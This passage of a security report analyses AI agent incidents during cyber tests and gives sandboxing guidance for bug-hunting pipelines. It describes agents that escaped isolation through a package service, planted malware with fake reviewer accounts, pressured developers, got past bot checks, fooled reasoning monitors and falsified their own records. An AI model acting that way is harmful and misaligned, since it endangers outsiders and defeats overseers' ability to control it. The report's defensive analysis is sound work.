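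The hundredfold reduction is impressive for a change of harness and instructions, but it comes from preliminary experiments that OpenAI designed after the incident, when it knew which behaviour to look for. It might also be too small at this scale. About 700 agents joined the attack, so a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven. A single agent started the main message board, and the others learned from it. Instructions reduce the number of agents that misbehave, but the isolated environment still has to contain the few that do.

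The claim about monitoring describes the system OpenAI had in August, which may be better than the one it could have used in July. The monitor works because these models were very open in their written reasoning, even about their plans to deceive the scorer, but a future model may be less open. An earlier warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff left a test running even after they received an alert and correctly traced it to that test.

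### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off the research machines' network access. It later removed the package service from that environment. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the research model and the models derived from it. It also paused a type of training for its newest models while it strengthened its defences and tested them with attacks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

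In July, a single weak service was enough to connect the agents to the internet. The new isolation rules are meant to contain agents even if part of the system fails. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, behind two separate layers of network controls. It can't access the internet, either directly or through another service, but work that needs web pages can use a store of saved ones. OpenAI is also trying to prevent an agent that takes over a machine from changing the network rules around it.

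Any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol must now have its reasoning monitored whenever it uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training that rewards success). For the more capable Astra models, the rule covers all tool use.

The most important change may be the 30-minute rule. A severe alert now pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI also aims to send the page within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an hour might pass between detection and the pause. The agents needed several hours to spread through Hugging Face after they first ran code there, so a pause within an hour would have prevented much of the damage.

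The rule still works only if people obey it under pressure, and a pause is expensive when a test involves thousands of agents. OpenAI is building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. The rule applies to the new reasoning monitors, whereas the June alert came from a network security tool. OpenAI should apply the same standard to both kinds of alert.

Finally, OpenAI is changing how it trains its models. Its scoring systems will now reward them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other exercises teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents. This addresses the cause most directly but is hard to get right. A model rewarded for stopping may learn to call a difficult task impossible, and a bug-hunting agent that gives up early will miss the subtle flaws it is useful for finding. The training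 therefore needs many tasks that look impossible but have a known solution. OpenAI hasn't yet published results showing how well this works.

### What the test says about a bug-hunting pipeline

OpenAI's test ran without safeguards, so it shows what agents can do but not how often an agent searching Firefox or Chrome for bugs would try to break out. The test combined a model trained for persistence, unusually large budgets and thousands of agents running at once. None of the browser makers has described a set-up like that.

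But some of the same conditions exist in ordinary pipelines. Filters that stop a model from writing exploits also make it harder to prove that a bug is real. A maker that needs working proofs may therefore have to do without these filters, as OpenAI did, and should keep the other three safeguards in the table. OpenAI measured the effect of its own harness and instructions. Mozilla and Google wrote their own, and neither has published a comparable figure.

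Bug-hunting agents can also get impossible tasks. Mozilla's harness, for instance, sends an agent back to work if the browser doesn't crash, even when the code has no bug. The agent is then in much the same position as the ones that got stuck on ExploitGym. Mozilla has reported nothing worse than a few false proofs, and its short-lived machines limit how far an agent can get. Even so, its harness should accept "no bug found" as a good answer after a reasonable effort.

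The most practical lesson for anyone building an isolated environment is that blocking direct internet access is not enough. OpenAI had blocked it, but the agents could still use the package service, which had internet access. Anthropic's advice to install everything first and then close the network avoids this problem and also stops separate runs from leaving messages for each other in a shared service.

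Companies that build agents should also look for flaws in the software that confines them. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes for a new version of the package service credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. OpenAI is now building tools that use its models to attack its research environments regularly. Before trusting an isolated environment to hold anything, a company with a good bug-hunting agent could have the agent examine the environment's code on a machine with no network connection.

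## Tests of how often models leave their task

The breach at Hugging Face was one of several such incidents. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had also reported agents attacking real outsiders during cybersecurity tests. It is hard to say how often this happens, because measured rates range from under 0.1% to about 80%, depending on the model, the task and what the testers count.

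### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. Each agent had to solve a challenge on its own, such as finding a protected piece of data. A virtual machine isolated it from AISI's other systems, but it had open internet access to download tools. AISI had switched off the model makers' filters against hacking.

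In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs in total, about nine each, so a rate as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's could easily have gone undetected.

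The figure for Mythos 5 is rough too, because its runs influenced one another. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and acted on them.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook two software developers for part of the test because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet addresses, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It submitted a pull request with hidden malware, disguised as a bug fix, to a real open-source project. It then created a second account, posing as an independent reviewer, to vouch for the code, and emailed the developers to press them to accept it. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent said it had made a mistake and replaced the malware with a different version.

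GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six internet services, getting past four tests meant to keep out bots. It put a malicious server online, but the attack failed because the server used a network port that no real system would have contacted.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, but AISI had already given the agents internet access, so they did not need to.

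### What AISI asked for, and what it changed

AISI asked the agents only to solve the range. It didn't forbid them from approaching anyone outside it, because it had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told not to. The agents came up with the fake identities, the malware and the emails themselves.

A mistake in the instructions made the problem worse by leading the agent, in some runs, to believe that no solution existed within the task's limits. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position on the unsolved ExploitGym tasks. But the mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the range properly.

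On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which describes an agent whose task was impossible because of another set-up error. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI strengthened its systems afterwards, but the July ranges still had open internet access. It now accepts that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of that access as models improved.

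The alert on 28 July came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This was a much better response than OpenAI's in June, though the agents had been active for about three days by then. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that detection after the fact would not be enough.

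AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes. The first is tighter limits on internet access, which staff must now justify giving to an agent. The second is monitoring during tests, which is meant to block out-of-task actions as they happen. The third is a review of test design, with extra checks that should confirm that each task has a solution within its limits. AISI already had detailed network controls on all its other evaluations. The hacking tests needed these controls most, but AISI had left them off to make the tests more realistic.

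### Telling the model that its target is real

In a follow-up published on 23 October and described in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI tested an obvious defence, which is to make sure the agent knows which people and systems are real. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and let it continue. It attacked just as often as before. When they asked whether going ahead would be harmful, it often agreed that it would, and then went ahead anyway. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it carry on with the task.

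Anthropic replayed the same incident from a point partway through the run. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in only 21% of full runs; the replay rate is much higher because the replays started after the agent had already failed to solve the task and was close to attacking. Still, the large gap between models shows that the choice of model matters. A company using Mythos 5 can't rely on a written warning to keep it away from outsiders.

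### Incidents at Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic found its own cases by searching its records. In September it described four, all from tests built by the same outside partner. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) identifies the partner as the security firm Irregular. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

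OpenAI disclosed a similar error at Irregular, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The table also includes an earlier case that Anthropic reported in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | What the testers told it to do | What it added |
|---|---|---|
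| Claude Mythos Preview | Escape its isolated environment and send a researcher a message | Posted details of its exploit on public websites |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Retrieve a flag from a fictional target | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public store for Python software, and used credentials from a system that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same kind of task | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records |
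| Anthropic research model | The same kind of task | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The same kind of task | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort the task |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | Complete a simulated test involving a fictional company | Broke into a real website with the same name |

Mythos Preview went outside its task when it published the exploit, which could have helped other people attack similar systems. The case became known for the unexpected email the researcher received, although sending a message was part of the task.

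In the four September cases, the instructions did not specify which systems the model could attack, so the models broke no explicit rule about scope. They should still have checked before attacking a company they had found on the internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed that the test included it. When Anthropic replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. For a model like Opus 4.7, stating the scope clearly is a useful guardrail that takes little effort.

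Mythos 5 was harder to stop. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real, and separate copies of the model recognised it much more readily when they saw it without the rest of the run. Anthropic found that the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's edited summaries didn't stop it, perhaps because they concerned a different run and worded the facts differently.

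These incidents were rare in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or roughly one run in 23,500, but missed the Opus 4.6 case. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

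The Indian Express reports that Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents, so the problem is not limited to one company's training methods.

### What the measured rates count

The published rates are not interchangeable. The table compares the main ones.

| Test | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Higher-severity flags in simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol 0.13%, GPT-6 Astra 0.06% |
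| AISI, published in July | Attempts to cheat in hacking tests | 7.8–14.1%, depending on the model |
| AISI, the July incident | Runs with actions against real outsiders | Mythos 5 21%, GPT-5.6 Sol 3% |
| Anthropic, September | Severely harmful actions when the only solution was out of scope | Mythos 5 about 80%, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% |
| OpenAI, September | Attempts on off-limits targets in very hard tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol 56%, GPT-6 Astra 0% |

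Even a low rate of cheating can produce many cases, because a bug-hunting pipeline runs its agents many times. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of its runs, it would cheat in about 80 of 10,000 runs, and more likely than not at least once in the first 87. Scanning the nearly 6,000 Firefox files in Anthropic's first study twice, at one file per run, would take more than 10,000 runs.

Most cheating harms nobody outside the test. AISI defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules, taken to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. This includes searching the web for the answer, probing the scoring software and attacking the wrong machine. An agent that cheats by changing a test setting to make Firefox crash produces a false bug report, which a second check can catch, but no later check can undo a break-in at another company.

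A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee a low rate of attacks on outsiders. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it misunderstood which target it had permission to attack, not because it was looking for a shortcut. Verifying findings protects a pipeline against cheating, and limiting network access protects outsiders.

In the AISI study of cheating, all five models cheated in some runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI suspects that training methods matter more than ability. The rates are minimums because the AI monitor that counted cases may have missed some.

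Ordinary coding work produces far fewer serious problems than the hacking tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation. Its monitoring raised 34 higher-severity flags for GPT-6 Astra (about 6 per 10,000 tasks) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 13 per 10,000), according to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Searching for bugs probably falls between ordinary coding and the hacking tests, because the agent is trying to break a program but doesn't need to attack anyone's live systems.

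### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

The 0% in the table comes from a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach. The test, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed "honeypots", tempting but forbidden targets, in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the honeypots in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol in what appears to be the same comparison. In another test, where a second model blocked one of the agent's actions, Astra never tried to get around the decision.

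AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite result, with Astra attacking outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install, as Mythos 5 tried to do in July. AISI used language models to simulate everything the agent interacted with, so no real person or system was at risk. It also switched off the filters that might have blocked the attacks.

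Both results can be true. OpenAI's honeypots imitated the situation in which its agents had already misbehaved, and Astra may have learned to behave well in that situation without learning to leave open-source maintainers alone. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a test with no failures doesn't prove a model reliable in other settings. MindStudio, a software company, reports that Astra took unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 runs in another set of simulated hacking tests, down from 60 of 499 in an earlier configuration.

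A model that suspects AISI's simulations are fictional may behave worse in them than it would in reality. Anthropic saw signs of this when it tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. But Mythos 5 made similar statements while attacking real systems, so developers shouldn't dismiss these results. The safest course is to test a model in the pipeline's own harness, include some tasks that have no permitted solution, and count how often it leaves its task.

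### Monitors that believe the model

A company can't find out how often its agents leave their task just by asking them. In AISI's cheating study, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning beforehand.

Monitors that read the reasoning have a similar weakness. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of its first three incidents. Those that review an agent's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because they too accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

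The agents that breached Hugging Face wrote openly about their plans, but later models may not. GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When researchers told Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A pipeline should monitor its agents' actions as well as their reasoning, including which addresses they contact and which accounts they create. AISI's first clue in July was a connection to Tor, which the agent could not have hidden with any explanation.

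### How strong the isolated environment must be

If a few agents in every thousand may leave their task, the isolated environment has to withstand an attack by a skilled hacker. In tests OpenAI reported in September, experts set GPT-6 Astra to work on a browser and an operating system with extra protections against attack. Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the browser and combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

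OpenAI also gave Astra 20 recent high-severity flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra ran code of its own choosing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. These V8 results reflect the access OpenAI gives defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, not the default settings. A bug-hunting pipeline may well use that access.

An isolated environment can be harder to attack than an ordinary computer because it can omit most of the accounts, shared services and connections that an attacker could start from. It may still reveal more than its owner expects. In April, AISI reported that the open-source agent OpenClaw, running in an isolated environment on AISI's research platform, had worked out AISI's name and a human operator's identity despite measures to prevent this.

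Keeping software up to date and closing known holes is no longer enough to contain the strongest models, because they can find new holes. A pipeline that uses these models should run them in a disposable virtual machine with few connections. The controls on those connections should run on separate machines that the agent can't administer, and an alarm should automatically stop the job if the agent tries to reach anything else.

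## Official guidance and a UK government trial: which guardrails are considered necessary

Government agencies also recommend confining agents tightly. In June 2026, the UK government described a month-long trial of bug-hunting agents on its own code, in which teams from nine government organisations spent £13,000 on model use and reported 407 findings.

### Three ways to search government code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK's technology department, organised the trial as a series of weekly hackathons. It gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. The UK Government describes three of the resulting pipelines.

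One team built a chain of six agents, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent read and challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's rating after establishing that there was a backup mechanism. People decided which findings to escalate. A team member checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with false positives.

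Another team first ran four ordinary scanning programs, which apply fixed rules. Gitleaks, for example, looks for passwords and keys that developers have left in code. The scanners produced a ranked list of leads. A model then read the source code around each lead, and sub-agents tried to combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack. For instance, one weakness might reveal a user's account number, and another might let an attacker use that number without a password. Finally, a model checked whether each attack was feasible.

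A third department had already audited hundreds of its services. It turned what it had learned into five Claude Skills, which are reusable instructions that the model loads for a particular kind of task. Different staff could then examine different repositories in the same way.

The government describes the manual checks in detail only for the six-agent chain, but says all the teams kept a human expert involved in anything that mattered. Departments fixed every critical weakness, including the build-system flaw that let an outsider run code by posting a comment. They found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

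The model cost works out at only about £32 per finding, but that excludes the cost of the staff who built the pipelines, checked the results and fixed the code. The 407 findings include weaknesses that departments already knew about and had protected against, and the government has not published how many were new.

The organisers concluded that pipeline design mattered more than the choice of model. The best results came from giving models narrow tasks within a fixed structure, and many slightly weaker models scanned code about as well as the best ones. The agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, so a badly chosen target wasted money and reviewers' time.

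The government has since expanded the work under the name Project Dromos, and by December it had found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws*. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) gives the total from parliamentary papers as 1,352 flaws in 548 repositories, over two pilots. If the hackathons were the first pilot, the second found about 945 flaws. The government is spending another £24 million on AI tools for cyber defence.

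### Public code first, closed code next

The teams scanned only code that the government had already published. UK departments publish new source code unless they have a specific reason not to, and they examine it closely before publishing. The teams could therefore send it to a model's maker with little further review. A leak from the maker's servers would expose only code that was already public.

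The list of unfixed findings was still sensitive, but the government's account of the trial doesn't cover how the teams stored it, where the agents ran or what the agents could access.

The government planned to extend the scans to closed code in the second phase. It has not said whether any of the 1,352 flaws are in closed code. Closed code is more likely than open code to contain passwords, internal addresses or details of how a department detects fraud, because it has not been through the checks that come before publication. A department could first run a scanner such as Gitleaks on its own machines and remove any credentials it finds, but the rest of the code would still go to the model's maker.

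Anthropic usually requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it keep their data. That is reasonable for public code, but a department may have to refuse it for closed code. The department could negotiate an exception or run an open-weight model on its own machines. Running its own model is more attractive because the trial found that slightly weaker models scan code about as well, though Mozilla got better results when it moved to a stronger model.

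Running a model on its own machines would also protect the department from losing access to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* noted that it was unclear how the US export controls on Anthropic's models, which began that same month, would affect the UK's hackathons. The US lifted the controls within weeks, but a government that depends on foreign models for its defence can't count on access being restored so quickly.

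### Questions to ask before scanning

In *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities*, published on 11 May 2026, a month before the UK's results, the NCSC warned other organisations not to rush into similar projects. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the NCSC's main argument is that finding flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for ranking and fixing them.

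The NCSC wants organisations to ask what they are trying to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it. It says that for most of them, installing existing fixes and controlling access matter more than hunting for zero-days. In 2025, more than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers, and the US list of vulnerabilities known to be used by attackers grew by about 400. Only around 40 of those 400 were zero-days when the attacks began.

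These figures are a good reason for a hospital to install its updates before it buys an AI scanner. They are less relevant to Google and Mozilla, which have to write the fixes for Chrome and Firefox before anyone can install them. The figures also cover 2025, before cheap models could turn a public fix into a working attack within a day, so the share of flaws that attackers use may well rise.

Organisations that go ahead should consider what the model could leak, whether it can reach live systems, what permissions it has and how long its maker keeps their data. If another company hosts the model, they should find out where the servers are and which country's laws apply. The NCSC recommends starting with whatever outsiders can reach from the internet, and having both AI and people verify the results.

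New Zealand's agency gives shorter and more practical instructions. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), published on 18 June, advises organisations that use AI to find vulnerabilities to:

- limit what the AI can do and reach to what its job requires
- ideally give it access only to a test or development system
- run it under a service account (an account for a program instead of a person) with only the permissions it needs
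- run it in an isolated environment
- check their legal duties, since a hosted model may send source code to its maker

An agent that followed this advice on the caption bug would work on a test copy of the browser, under an account that couldn't change the official code or read the bug database. NCSC-NZ also wants organisations to filter out false positives and to fix root causes and whole classes of flaws. Its list doesn't specify how strong the isolated environment should be or whether the agent may use the internet, but the UK agency addressed both questions in August.

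### The August advice: autonomy first

The NCSC published *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI* on 20 August, after AISI and several companies reported agents attacking outsiders. The NCSC will replace this interim advice with formal guidance. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, the advice is meant for organisations of any size that build environments for agents.

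The NCSC starts with how much autonomy the agent needs. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the agency's three options: a person can approve each action beforehand, watch the agent and step in when necessary, or leave it to work alone. A bug-hunting pipeline can use a different option at each stage. For example, an agent that looks for the caption bug in a disposable machine might work alone, while a person approves any change to the official code.

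Organisations should then write down what the agent may do, which "red lines" it must not cross and when it should stop and ask. The NCSC warns that an agent has no common sense and may take a goal too literally. On long tasks, agents often shorten their earlier notes to save space and may drop an important limit. For instance, a Firefox agent could lose the rule that it may alter only the content process, and then plant a bug in the parent process. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions.

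However, the NCSC doesn't want organisations to depend on instructions, or on the safeguards a model's maker has built in. Attackers can bypass those safeguards, which may also be too weak for risky work. Evidence from the summer supports this warning. Mythos 5 attacked just as often after AISI told it that its target was a real person, and bug-hunting pipelines often have to switch off a model's filters to get a working proof. If a failure would do more harm than the organisation can accept, the NCSC advises adding controls outside the model. These might include a classifier, a second program that screens what the agent reads or does.

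The main control is an isolated environment, which the NCSC says agents should always have. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists five things this environment should limit: the agent's network connections, its credentials, the data it can read, its powers over its own machine and where its code runs. Together these make up the agent's "blast radius", everything it could damage if it went wrong.

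### Four levels of network access

The NCSC advises organisations to block all network connections by default where possible, and then allow only those the task needs. It describes four levels of restriction. For each level, the table gives an example written for this report, using the invented browser with the caption bug.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Example set-up | Main risk that remains |
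|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | A virtual machine with an ordinary connection, so the agent can download any tool it wants | The agent can attack outsiders or publish an unfixed flaw |
| 2 | An allowlist of addresses | A filter on another machine permits only the company's package store, its code server and the model | An approved service may pass data or commands to somewhere else |
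| 3 | Only the model's service | Engineers install the compiler and build the browser, then cut every connection except the one to the model | The model's maker receives the code and the findings |
| 4 | Nothing outside | The browser, the tools and an open-weight model all run on disconnected machines | The agent can still attack whatever is inside with it |

AISI ran its July tests at level 1, and the results show why that level is a poor choice for an agent with hacking skills. An organisation that needs some internet access but can't list every address in advance can instead send all traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests, and have the proxy hold unusual requests until a person approves them.

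GitLab, a code-hosting company, offers a typical level 2 system for agents that run in its customers' build systems. GitLab says the system intercepts every request and allows only those to approved domains and to four others that the agent always needs, including the service that runs it. The agent can write only to its working folder and a temporary one. The system reads a project's allowlist only from the main version of the code, so an outsider can't add an address just by opening a pull request.

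GitLab also warns that each service on an allowlist increases what an agent can reach, because an agent that takes over a service can use that service's connections. OpenAI's agents did this with the package service in July. Chrome's filter checks the program as well as the destination, but it doesn't remove this risk, since the agent may attack the service through an approved program.

At level 3 an agent has no package service to take over. Anthropic's recommended set-up for running proofs of concept, with everything installed beforehand, is at this level. An agent might still send data out over the remaining connection by using someone else's credentials to reach another account at the same model company. A proxy that adds the right credentials itself and removes any others would prevent this.

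Level 4 is possible even for one person with a good computer. In *The Sandboxed Local Agent*, a guide to finding vulnerabilities on an Apple computer, Winkler runs the agent and its model on the same machine. A separate program confines the agent, so safety doesn't depend on the agent's built-in limits. The guide ends with tests that include trying to reach the network, read and write forbidden files, and control other programs.

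An agent can still reach the internet when its model runs locally. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* explains that the agent's tools can open network connections, even though the model itself can't. People running agents on the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 have seen them try to contact invented web addresses, and nobody outside Alibaba, the model's maker, knows why. On Linux, the guide recommends putting the tools on a network with no outside access and letting them reach the model only through a connection inside the machine.

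Such set-ups can fail without anyone noticing. InsiderLLM tested a Linux setting that was supposed to cut off the network but let everything through. If GitLab's system can't create the isolated environment, it normally runs the agent anyway and only logs a warning. Administrators can now make the job fail instead, although GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container images. The NCSC advises organisations to check their configurations regularly. A pipeline could do this at the start of every job by trying to reach a forbidden address and starting the agent only if the attempt fails.

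Level 3 is the best choice for most bug-hunting on public code. The agent can still use a strong model, and it loses little because engineers can install what it needs in advance. Level 4 suits closed code that must stay on site and proofs of concept that attack the isolation software. The NCSC also recommends a disconnected environment for particularly risky work, with tools and information downloaded beforehand.

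### How far to separate the machine

The NCSC has a similar scale for compute isolation, which means separating the agent's machine from other work. At the lowest level, the agent runs beside other programs with nothing between them. At the highest, it has its own hardware. Containers are in between, as are virtual machines, which isolate the agent more strongly. Bug-hunters can choose a container or a virtual machine based on what the agent runs, as Anthropic advises, and keep separate hardware for proof-of-concept exploits that attack hypervisors such as Hyper-V.

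The NCSC also advises separating the agent, its supporting services and the model where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. With this separation, an agent that takes over its own machine can't immediately change the network filter or the logs. The agency warns that agents may find flaws in the controls around them, so it recommends several layers of isolation.

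A December test makes that warning more urgent. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had strong controls and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July breach, never succeeded. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. Isolation and monitoring therefore work best together, since each layer the agent has to break gives staff more time to notice the attack.

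### Credentials, records and the off switch

Each agent should have its own identity, separate from any person's, with only the permissions its task requires. The NCSC counts every key, login session and grant of access as part of the blast radius. It wants credentials to expire as soon as practical, and suggests that a proxy add them to requests so the agent never sees them. Such a proxy would have protected the model keys that researchers recovered from agents in build systems.

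Separate identities also help investigators, who can see which agent did what and switch off only that one. The NCSC wants organisations to keep the agent's transcripts together with records of its network traffic, where possible in a form that nobody can alter. This matters in practice because some agents in the July breach tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Agents that contact outsiders should also be easy to trace, for example through internet addresses that lead back to their owner. Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it.

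Finally, the NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on its agents immediately. Turner notes that stopping the agent's own program may not be enough. Staff may also need to cut its network access and its connection to the model. Cutting the model connection stops every copy of the agent at once, because an agent can't choose its next step without the model. But programs the agent has already started may keep running, so staff need to cut network access too. At level 4 the model runs inside the isolated environment, so staff need a way to shut down the whole environment from outside.

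A switch is useful only if somebody is ready to use it. The NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for each agent and running early experiments during office hours before letting agents work at night or weekends. OpenAI's June alert, which came on a Saturday, shows the value of that advice.

### Advice from the US and from security bodies

The closest US equivalent is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency wrote with their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian agency, ASD's ACSC, published it in May 2026, and it covers agents in general. The six agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering lower-risk alternatives for repetitive tasks, which may include dropping low-value tasks. In a bug-hunting pipeline,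 a fixed script can often rerun a proof of concept and record the crash instead of an agent.

Other US government work is less specific. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 report to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how defenders use AI to find flaws in source code and how attackers use it too. According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covers how an organisation manages risk rather than how to build an isolated environment.

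The same article, by the head of the software company Coder, surveys advice from security bodies. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the top ten risks for AI agents and a checklist of defences. MITRE, a US research organisation, catalogues attacks on AI systems. Neither offers a way to score a particular isolated environment.

The agent sandbox taxonomy, a draft scheme from March 2026, is an attempt to fill this gap. It rates the strength of seven layers, including the network, files, credentials and records, from 0 to 4. A limit that a program can ignore gets 1, and one that the operating system's core enforces irreversibly gets 3. A scheme like this would help outsiders judge Chrome's scan, because Google has listed the scan's limits but not what enforces them. The ratings only reflect how a limit is built, so the people running a pipeline would still need to test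 whether the limit holds.

In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, security testers at the chip company Nvidia call three controls mandatory for coding agents: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, blocking changes to files outside the working folder, and blocking changes to configuration files anywhere. The third matters because programs outside the isolated environment may later follow instructions in those files. Nvidia recommends a separate operating-system kernel for the agent but doesn't call it mandatory. Anthropic's stricter advice, to run proofs of concept in a virtual machine, is the better choice for bug-hunting.

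### What the agencies treat as essential

The agencies' wording shows which guardrails they consider essential. The UK agency says an organisation should "always" isolate its agents and "always" be able to stop them, and the joint guidance rules out unrestricted access. The agencies are less strict about other measures. The UK agency wants networks blocked and credentials short-lived "where possible", and New Zealand's agency recommends "ideally" using a test system. Both agencies helped write the joint guidance, so their agreement is not fully independent.

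The UK and New Zealand guidance differs mainly in emphasis. The UK's questions from May are about whether to use AI to find flaws at all, while New Zealand's list is for organisations that have already decided to. Only the UK's August advice sets out levels of isolation. Both agencies want people to check what the AI finds, but they say much less about AI-written patches. New Zealand's advice to fix root causes is sound, but it doesn't tell a maintainer how to recognise the third or so of patches that pass the usual tests and are still wrong.

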